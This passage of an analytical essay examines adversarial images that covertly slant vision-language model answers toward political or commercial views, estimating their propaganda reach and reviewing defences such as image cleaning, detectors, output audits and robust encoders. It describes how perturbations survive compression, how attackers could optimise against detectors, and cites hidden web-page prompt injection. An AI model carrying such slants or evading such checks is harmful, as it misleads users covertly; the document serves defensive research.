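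Opinions about candidates seem harder to change. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a study in which chatbots argued for a candidate in the 2024 US presidential election or in the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The US experiment had 2,306 participants. According to Bailey and Torres's *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (2025), the chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her after about six minutes. The participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, so it is unclear how well the result applies to ordinary use.

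More recent experiments compare models with skilled people and measure actions as well as opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than experts in written conversations. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), models tried to get people to sign real UK petitions without revealing this aim. The control group talked to a model about a neutral topic, such as recycling.

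These results make it plausible that AI text can serve propaganda. They are much weaker evidence for propaganda through images that slant a model's answers, because these images are not optimised to win an argument. For example, a cheerful description of a city at dusk may count as positive sentiment without giving the reader a reason to support anything.

### When people can see the picture

All the experiments above used text alone. A user who asks about an image can compare the answer with the picture, which might offer some protection against a slanted answer.

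In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested how a biased AI affects people's judgements. Participants saw a group of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. They then saw an AI's judgement and could change their own. The researchers had trained the AI on slightly biased human answers, and it called about 65% of the groups sad, although the true share was 50%.

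When the AI disagreed with them, participants changed their answer 32.7% of the time. Their first judgements, made before seeing the AI's answer, also became more biased. They called 49.9% of the groups sad before working with the AI, 56.3% while working with it, and 61.4% in the last block of trials.

Seeing the picture therefore doesn't prevent people from adopting an AI's bias. But the pictures in the experiment were ambiguous, people saw them only briefly, and they picked up the bias gradually over 300 trials. A meta-instruction affects only the pictures that carry it, and the user can look at them for as long as they like. The experiment is most relevant to an attacker who alters many similar pictures, such as every photograph of one politician.

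*Unconscious Other's Impression Changer* describes a related test with videos. Viewers saw an AI's estimate of how the people on screen felt, after the researchers had made the estimate more positive or more negative. The viewers' own impressions of those people shifted in the same direction.

### How much covertness adds

Propagandists might prefer images that slant an assistant's answers because people trust an assistant that seems neutral. This trust may help them, since Xu and colleagues found that summaries emphasising benefits had a larger effect on the attitudes of people who trusted AI more.

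In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested whether people are harder to persuade when they suspect a model is slanted. They asked 2,144 people in the US to talk with ChatGPT, which tried to correct a mistaken economic belief they held, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 when people got no warning. It fell by only 0.86 points, or 28% less, when the researchers first warned people that the model was biased against their own party.

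Two other studies tested different warnings. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), participants were persuaded less when a card shown before the conversation disclosed that the chatbot was meant to persuade them and gave its exact instructions. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that warnings also helped protect participants who read them before talking to a model.

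Some warnings don't help, though. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports no significant difference in persuasion between people who thought a message came from an AI and those who thought it came from a human. According to Science News, a disclaimer that AI can make mistakes did not protect people in the autocomplete experiments. Fisher and colleagues found that people who noticed the model's bias were swayed about as much as those who did not.

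One way to reconcile these results is that people are not much affected by learning that a text comes from an AI or that AI is fallible, but become more resistant when they learn that a particular model is working against them. A slanting image hides this information, so its covertness probably helps the attacker.

The advantage may be modest, however. Even after the strongest warning in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, ChatGPT kept about 72% of its effect. If this also applied to propaganda, someone who argued openly could make up the loss by reaching about 40% more people (1 / 0.72 ≈ 1.39). A partisan account on social media might lose much more than 28%, though, because many people would ignore it altogether.

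### How many answers could an image slant?

The success rates allow a rough estimate of an image's reach. If users ask Q questions about the image, a is the share of slanted answers with the altered image and c is the clean rate, then

extra slanted answers = Q · (a − c)

The table gives the results for 10,000 questions, using Zhang and colleagues' rates.

| Slant and model | Clean rate | Rate with altered image | Extra slanted answers |
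| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive, MiniGPT-4 | 18% | 44% | 2,600 |
| Positive, MiniGPT-4, after JPEG compression | 18% | 23% | 500 |
| Negative, LLaVA | 3% | 5% | 200 |
| Republican, MiniGPT-4 | 0% | 45% | 4,500 |
| Republican, LLaVA | 0% | 18% | 1,800 |
| Positive, GPT-4o (image made on MiniGPT-4) | 28% | 23% | None |

For GPT-4o, the formula gives −500, meaning the altered images produced fewer positive answers than the clean ones. For the open models, the estimate assumes that users ask questions like those in the test and that the attacker optimised the image for the model they use. Few people use MiniGPT-4, so the GPT-4o row is more relevant to most real audiences.

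A slanted answer also has to change the reader's mind. Let s be the share of readers who change their view because the answer is slanted. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, the favourable assistant raised the share of people with a favourable view from 35% to 45%, so s was about 10%. If s were the same here, the 2,600 extra answers from MiniGPT-4 would change about 260 minds. This is probably an overestimate, because the people in that experiment wrote a whole post with a strongly biased assistant, and the researchers measured their views only shortly afterwards.

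Most people who see a picture online never ask a model about it. Suppose that 1% do, a figure invented for this example. A million views would then lead to 10,000 questions and 260 changed minds. An openly slanted caption under the same picture would match this if it persuaded just one viewer in about 3,800. If 10% of viewers asked a model, the caption would still have to persuade only one in about 380.

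### Why not write the propaganda openly?

The main objection to using slanting images for propaganda is that a caption reaches more people. Everyone who sees a post can read its caption, on any device and without a susceptible model. The caption also survives compression, and its author controls every word. A slanting image takes more effort to make, works only some of the time, and affects only people who ask a model about it.

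AI has also made open propaganda very easy to produce. Jose and colleagues asked three models for propaganda articles on 1,000 topics. Their detector, which agreed closely with human experts, classified 99% of the articles from GPT-4o and Mistral Small 3 as propaganda, and 77% of those from Llama 3.1. When they instructed GPT-4o beforehand not to produce propaganda, the rate was still 99%.

Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the security company Recorded Future on CopyCop, a propaganda operation that has already used generative AI to rewrite legitimate news, with explicit instructions to add a political slant. CopyCop's operators used the model themselves, so they could check each article before publishing it, whereas someone who posts an image that slants a model's answers never sees those answers.

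An attacker can also influence a victim's assistant by hiding text on a web page, as Greshake and colleagues did with Bing Chat. This requires no optimisation or access to the model's weights, but the attacker must control the page's text, so it isn't an option for someone who can only share a picture.

One possible reply to the objection is that the attacker can deny responsibility. The attacker never publishes a slanted sentence. The answers appear in private conversations, differ from one user to the next, and look like the assistant's own opinion, so a fact-checker has no public text to examine. If someone complains, the attacker can blame the chatbot. This could matter to a government or company that would suffer if people traced an open campaign to it. But the altered picture is evidence of tampering. Anyone who finds the original can compare the two files and ask a model the same questions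 about both, although this would not necessarily reveal who altered the picture.

An attacker may also benefit from people's trust in the assistant, and the experiments with warnings give this some support. That trust is most useful for reaching people who would ignore a partisan post but might ask an assistant for a neutral explanation. It adds little if the attacker mainly wants to encourage existing supporters.

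Reusable patterns would save work, because a website could add one of Lan and colleagues' patches or borders to every photograph it publishes without a new optimisation for each. Patches may also withstand compression better. When Zhang and colleagues used a visible patch on MiniGPT-4, 52% of answers were positive even after JPEG compression. However, a visible pattern on every picture would make tampering harder to deny, and a reusable pattern would not increase the share of viewers who ask a model about what they see.

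The objection is therefore convincing for ordinary social media posts, but it is weaker for automated services. A news site or search engine might use a VLM to describe each picture once and show the description to everyone. No reader would have to ask a question, and a slanted description would reach the whole audience under the service's name. An attack on a single picture would slant the description for every reader or for none, but an attacker who supplied many pictures would succeed with some of them if the service's model were susceptible and the alteration survived the service's image processing.

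## What detects or blocks slanting images?

Many AI services already filter text for harmful content, but this is unlikely to stop slanted answers. Llama Guard, for example, is a language model that checks a chatbot's inputs and outputs for unsafe material. An answer that presents a fall in a share price as a chance to buy contains no threats, abuse or dangerous instructions. A user could get the same words by legitimately asking for an optimistic reading of the chart, so the answer alone doesn't show whether the user wanted the slant or an image covertly caused it.

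Lan and colleagues expect their biased answers to get past moderation services and safety models for this reason, although they did not test any. In cruder cases, a profanity filter would flag their obscene description of the city, and a list of known malicious addresses could block the link that some of Zhang and colleagues' images add.

For subtler slants, a defender can clean the picture before the model processes it, look for signs of tampering, check the answers, or train the model differently.

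### Cleaning the picture

A perturbation depends on coordinated changes to many pixels, so changing the pixels again may disrupt it. Zhang and colleagues tested three ways to do this on MiniGPT-4:

- JPEG compression discards fine detail that people barely notice.
- Gaussian noise shifts each pixel by a small random amount.
- DiffPure adds noise to the picture, then uses an image-generating model to remove it, ideally along with the perturbation.

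They tried these on pictures with a faint perturbation and on pictures with a visible patch.

| Picture | Cleaning | Positive | Negative | Neutral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | None | 18% | 16% | 66% |
| Faint perturbation | None | 44% | 33% | 70% |
| | JPEG | 23% | 10% | 63% |
| | Gaussian noise | 66% | 32% | 64% |
| | DiffPure | 23% | 11% | 72% |
| Visible patch | None | 54% | 33% | 67% |
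| | JPEG | 52% | 26% | 70% |
| | Gaussian noise | 55% | 32% | 69% |
| | DiffPure | 25% | 18% | 68% |

JPEG and DiffPure removed most of the faint perturbation's effect. Zhang and colleagues write that Gaussian noise gave similar results, but this doesn't match their figures. With noise, 66% of answers were positive, more than with no cleaning, and the negative rate barely fell, to 32%, which they highlight in their table as a case where the attack still works. The 66% may be a misprint, because it is hard to see why random noise would strengthen a slant. Either way, the published results don't support noise as a defence.

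The visible patch survived JPEG compression almost intact, probably because its pixels can take any value and form bold patterns that compression preserves. Only DiffPure had a large effect on it. But DiffPure relies on the picture resembling those in its image generator's training data. A generator trained on photographs might redraw the lines or labels of a stock chart, which could mislead the user more than the slant would.

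Lan and colleagues tested cleaning at different strengths on LLaVA-1.5. The table gives the share of multiple-choice questions on which the model picked the critical answer. The faint perturbation was on the city photograph, and the patch and border were on landscapes.

| Cleaning | Faint perturbation | Patch | Border |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean picture, for comparison | 18.5% | 28.3% | 28.3% |
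| None | 74.1% | 45.0% | 53.3% |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 48.2% | 40.0% | 41.7% |
| JPEG, quality 30 | 29.6% | 35.0% | 33.3% |
| Shrinking to half size | 31.5% | 36.7% | 38.3% |
| Enlarging | 61.1% | 43.3% | 46.7% |
| Weaker noise | 42.6% | 41.7% | 41.7% |
| Stronger noise | 20.4% | 38.3% | 35.0% |

The noise had a standard deviation of 15 or 40 brightness levels for the faint perturbation, and 20 or 100 for the patch and border. Strong enough noise can therefore work. Zhang and colleagues don't state how much noise they added, which makes their odd result harder to interpret.

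Mild JPEG compression left just over half of the faint perturbation's effect in place. Stronger cleaning removed more of it but visibly damaged the picture. Shrinking a picture to half its width and height, for instance, discards three-quarters of its pixels, which could make the small print on a chart unreadable. An operator who applies stronger cleaning to every upload damages all users' pictures to stop a few altered ones.

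These results may also overstate how well cleaning works. The patch affected LLaVA-1.5's open-ended answers far more than its multiple-choice ones, but Lan and colleagues did not report open-ended scores after cleaning. Users might therefore still get harsh answers.

Cleaning also depends on whoever runs the model. A company that runs a model online can clean every uploaded image, but people who run an open model on their own computers may not. Attackers can test their images on the same open model before posting them.

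An attacker who expects cleaning can compress or shrink the picture during each step of the optimisation, which favours pixel changes whose effect survives. Both groups warn of this, but neither tested a faint perturbation made this way. Zhang and colleagues tested only the patch, which users can see, and left a hidden version to future work.

### Comparing a picture with its own copies

A defender can also look for altered pictures without cleaning them. Flipping a photograph barely changes what it shows, so an image encoder should produce similar vectors for the original and the flipped copy. A perturbation relies on the exact values and positions of pixels, so flipping an altered picture may disrupt the perturbation and change the vector much more.

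Zhang and colleagues made six kinds of edited copies of each picture and measured the average cosine similarity between the picture and its copies. The average was 0.860 for clean pictures and 0.605 for altered ones on MiniGPT-4, and 0.496 and 0.310 on InstructBLIP. On LLaVA it was 0.452 and 0.396, with standard deviations of 0.174 and 0.153, so the scores for clean and altered pictures overlapped heavily.

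They did not turn these similarities into detection rates, but a rough conversion is possible. A common measure of a detector is its AUROC, the probability that a random altered picture looks more suspicious to it than a random clean one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. If the similarities follow normal distributions, then

AUROC = Φ( (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²) )

where m₁ and s₁ are the mean and standard deviation for clean pictures, m₂ and s₂ are those for altered ones, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For LLaVA this gives about 60%, which is little better than guessing. For MiniGPT-4, horizontal flips alone give about 99% (0.990 ± 0.007 for clean pictures, 0.706 ± 0.122 for altered ones).

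The choice of edit matters a lot. Blurring gives only about 67% on MiniGPT-4. On LLaVA, changing the colours gives the wrong result, because altered pictures resembled their edited copies more than clean pictures resembled theirs. A defender would have to find out which edits work for each model. Zhang and colleagues had only 15 clean pictures to learn from.

### A detector tested on slanting images

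*DE-FIVE* (Zhong, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector directly on slanting images. The test set had 25 ImageNet photographs and 300 altered versions made with Zhang and colleagues' method. The meta-objectives covered language, politics, formality, spam and sentiment.

Half of the detector needs only the picture. It uses the Fourier transform, which describes a picture as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies represent broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies represent edges and fine texture. The detector averages two numbers:

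- The ratio of energy at high frequencies to energy at low frequencies.
- Σ q·log q, where q is each frequency's share of the total magnitude. This is close to zero when a few frequencies hold nearly all the magnitude, and becomes more negative as the magnitude spreads over more of them.

The other half needs access to the model's image encoder. It makes 50 copies of the picture, each with a random 99% hidden, averages the encoder's vectors for these copies, and subtracts the vector for the full picture. It then measures the cosine similarity between this difference and the average difference for 32 known malicious images. The final score weights the Fourier half at 0.2 and the encoder half at 0.8.

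Zhong and colleagues compared their detector with existing ones, most of which were designed to detect jailbreaks. JailGuard checks for inconsistencies when the input changes slightly. The perplexity method flags text that is improbable according to a language model. VLMGuard trains a classifier on unlabelled examples. The table gives each method's AUROC on LLaVA-1.6.

| Detector | Politics | Sentiment | Average over five groups |
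| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JailGuard | 68.2% | 64.4% | 66.6% |
| Perplexity | 79.3% | 92.5% | 79.7% |
| VLMGuard | 88.2% | 95.4% | 92.9% |
| Fourier half only | 86.7% | 86.3% | 86.5% |
| Encoder half only | 95.6% | 91.9% | 92.2% |
| Both halves | 95.3% | 96.2% | 95.4% |

This is the strongest evidence that a detector can catch slanting images, and it covers political slant. But the test used only 25 clean photographs, so a single false alarm would mean a false-alarm rate of 4%. That is too small a sample to show whether the detector would be accurate enough for a service that handles millions of ordinary pictures, including charts and screenshots.

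Zhong and colleagues also chose the weight of 0.2 because it gave the best results, apparently on the same test images. This probably matters little, since the average stays above 93% for weights from 0.1 to 0.3. More seriously, they did not test the detector against attackers who know about it. Such an attacker could add a term to the optimisation that keeps the detector's score low.

### What happens when the attacker knows the detector

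*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) did test such attackers, but with images that make CLIP-style models choose the wrong category, not with slanting images.

One detector scores how closely each picture matches 70 general descriptions of things such as animals, vehicles, food and scenes. It condenses the 70 scores into 43 numbers, which measure, for example, how concentrated the scores are, whether related descriptions get similar scores, and how much the scores change when the picture shifts slightly. A small neural network then uses these numbers to classify the picture as clean or altered.

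The AUROC was between 91% and nearly 100% against ordinary attacks. It stayed above 90% when the network trained on only one type of attack and was tested on others. When the attacks also tried to fool the detector, the average AUROC fell to 79.3% on CIFAR-10 and 83.8% on STL-10, two collections of small photographs. Vashagh and Razavi-Far describe this as substantial remaining performance, and the detector beat the four others in the same test. But in practice, these scores would mean many missed attacks or many false alarms.

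The detector might work on slanting images, because they also change the encoder's output and usually have a larger perturbation budget than these attacks. But a slanting image should leave the model able to recognise the picture's subject, so the scores for "animal" or "food" may change less than in a misclassification attack. The detector takes about 30 milliseconds per picture on a data-centre GPU.

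### Checking the answers

An output check doesn't depend on how the attacker altered the picture, but it needs a standard for what an unslanted answer would look like. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, use a model's own earlier answers as the standard. Their audit tests whether a provider has changed a model's ideological stance:

1. Ask the model a fixed set of questions, several times each, and store the answers.
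2. Ask the same questions again later.
3. Convert all the answers to vectors, average each batch, and compute the cosine similarity between the two averages.
4. Shuffle the answers to each question between the two batches many times, recomputing the similarity each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a similarity as low as the real one, report a change.

The shuffling shows how much the batches would differ by chance. In tests with religious and political system prompts on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4, the audit was right 95% to 100% of the time. It was right in all 50 tests on Grok 4.

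As designed, this audit would miss a slanting image because the auditor asks text questions without the attacker's picture, and the model itself hasn't changed. An auditor could adapt the method to a single suspicious picture by comparing answers about it with answers about a cleaned copy. The check for spun models is similar, but it changes a name instead of a picture. However, Kröger and Barkett note that even typing errors in a system prompt can trigger the statistical test, so blurring a harmless picture to clean it might too. JailGuard's 66.6% on slanting images also suggests that looking for inconsistencies isn't enough by itself.

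*VISTA* describes an audit that uses other models as the standard. It puts the same questions about the same pictures to six VLMs, ten times each, and groups answers that mean the same thing. Each model gets a suspicion score for each question:

suspicion = confidence × divergence

Confidence is high when a model's ten answers agree, and divergence is high when they differ from other models' answers. Across 19 topics, the audit flagged 142 cases with a score of at least 0.6, and human reviewers confirmed 137 of them. In one, LLaVA-NeXT responded to pictures of McDonald's almost entirely with criticism of labour exploitation and unhealthy food. The audit also identified 14 of 15 models that the researchers had trained to be negative about a company, and wrongly flagged two of 15 trained on neutral answers.

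The auditor chooses the pictures, so the audit finds slants in models, not in images from strangers. Someone could run it on a suspicious picture, though, and it would help that slanting images transfer poorly, because the other models would probably answer normally. But many slanting images work less than half the time, so the audit could miss them. Suppose the other models all give the same ordinary answer, and the target model gives that answer five times and a single slanted one five times. The audit's formulas then give a confidence of about 0.60 and a divergence of about 0.56, for a score of 0.34. The score passes the threshold of 0.6 only when about eight of the ten answers are slanted. A lower threshold would catch weaker slants but produce more false alarms.

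### Judging one answer at a time

A language model can also judge a single answer without comparing it to earlier answers or other models. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, tested how well this works for what they call hidden intentions. They defined ten types, including political and commercial manipulation, and instructed models to express them in some answers. Half of the answers contained a hidden intention.

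As a judge, GPT-4.1 missed 12% of hidden intentions and wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary answers when it knew which type of intention to look for. When it had to look for manipulation in general, it missed 20% and wrongly flagged 19%. OpenAI's o3 missed 52% but rarely raised false alarms, while Claude Opus 4 missed 2% but wrongly flagged 66%. The more recent GPT-5.4 raised fewer false alarms than GPT-4.1 but missed more.

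Slanted answers are also probably rare in practice, which makes false alarms a bigger problem. If π is the share of answers that contain a hidden intention, the share of flagged answers that really contain one is

precision = TPR·π / ( TPR·π + FPR·(1 − π) )

where TPR is the share of hidden intentions that the judge catches and FPR is the share of ordinary answers that it wrongly flags. Suppose a service gives a million answers about pictures, and altered images have slanted 1,000 of them. GPT-4.1, even if told what to look for, would catch 880 of these but also flag 99,900 ordinary answers. Fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. The same problem affects image detectors.

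This approach could catch a slant that affects only one image, because the judge needs only one answer. It would probably catch the answer that linked a red apple to the redistribution of wealth. But Srivastav and colleagues made their manipulations obvious, and a careful slant would be harder to catch. A judge that reads only "this could be an opportunity for investors" can't detect that the model would have given a gloomier answer about the unaltered chart. Showing the judge the model's answers about both the picture it received and a cleaned copy might help, but Srivastav and colleagues tested only text, one answer at a time.

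### Training for political consistency

Phan and colleagues tried to reduce covert political bias by training Qwen3-14B, an open language model, with reinforcement learning. They used about 500 prompts to reward balanced rhetoric and about 500 to reward helpful answers.

For the first set, the reward is highest for answers that the judge places midway between the covertly left-leaning and right-leaning examples on a topic. This reward is multiplied by one for helpfulness, so the model can't earn a high reward by refusing or by hedging everything. The training raised Sentiment Consistency from 20.9% to 61.5% and Helpfulness Consistency from 51.6% to 95.1%. It also made the model's implicit valuations of the lives of different racial groups more equal on a test unlike the training.

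This training is a promising remedy for a model's own bias, but it doesn't address slanting images directly. All the training prompts are text, and the reward doesn't train the model to resist perturbations. An attacker with the trained model's weights could run the same search for pixels that bring the slant back. The training might or might not make that search harder.

A fair test would apply the training to the language model inside an open VLM, then make new slanting images for both the original and the trained version. Reusing old images would be misleading, since they might fail only because the weights had changed.

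### Robust image encoders

Adversarial training targets the perturbation itself. During training, the developer repeatedly searches for the most damaging perturbation within a budget and adjusts the model to withstand it. Mądry and colleagues did this for image classifiers. One way to apply it to a VLM is to retrain only the image encoder:

minimise over V′: average over x of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖V′(x + δ) − V(x)‖² ]

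Here V is the original encoder and V′ is the new one. If V′ gives nearly the same vectors for the altered picture as V gives for the clean one, the alteration barely changes the language model's input, and the slant should disappear. The defence would work without detecting the slant or having access to the user's question.

The main drawbacks of adversarial training are extra computation and lower accuracy. If each search takes ten gradient steps, training needs about 11 times as many passes through the encoder. The encoder may also learn to ignore small details that matter, such as faint lettering. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that adversarial training makes models like CLIP significantly less accurate even on simple photographs, and suggest that this is one reason developers rarely use it. But the loss of accuracy may not be inevitable. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial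 Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports a method that improves accuracy on both clean and altered pictures.

Lan and colleagues also object that such defences assume small perturbations and a fixed set of output classes, neither of which fits their attack. The objection about classes doesn't apply to the formula above, which compares vectors and uses no labels. The objection about size is more serious, because an encoder trained to withstand changes of 8/255, a standard limit for classifiers, may fail at the 16/255 used by Lan and colleagues or the 32/255 used by Zhang and colleagues. It would offer even less assurance against a visible patch, whose pixels can change by any amount.

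Neither group tested a robust encoder against its own images. A convincing test would give the attacker the new encoder's weights, allow the full 32/255 perturbation, and measure both the slant and the model's accuracy on ordinary questions.
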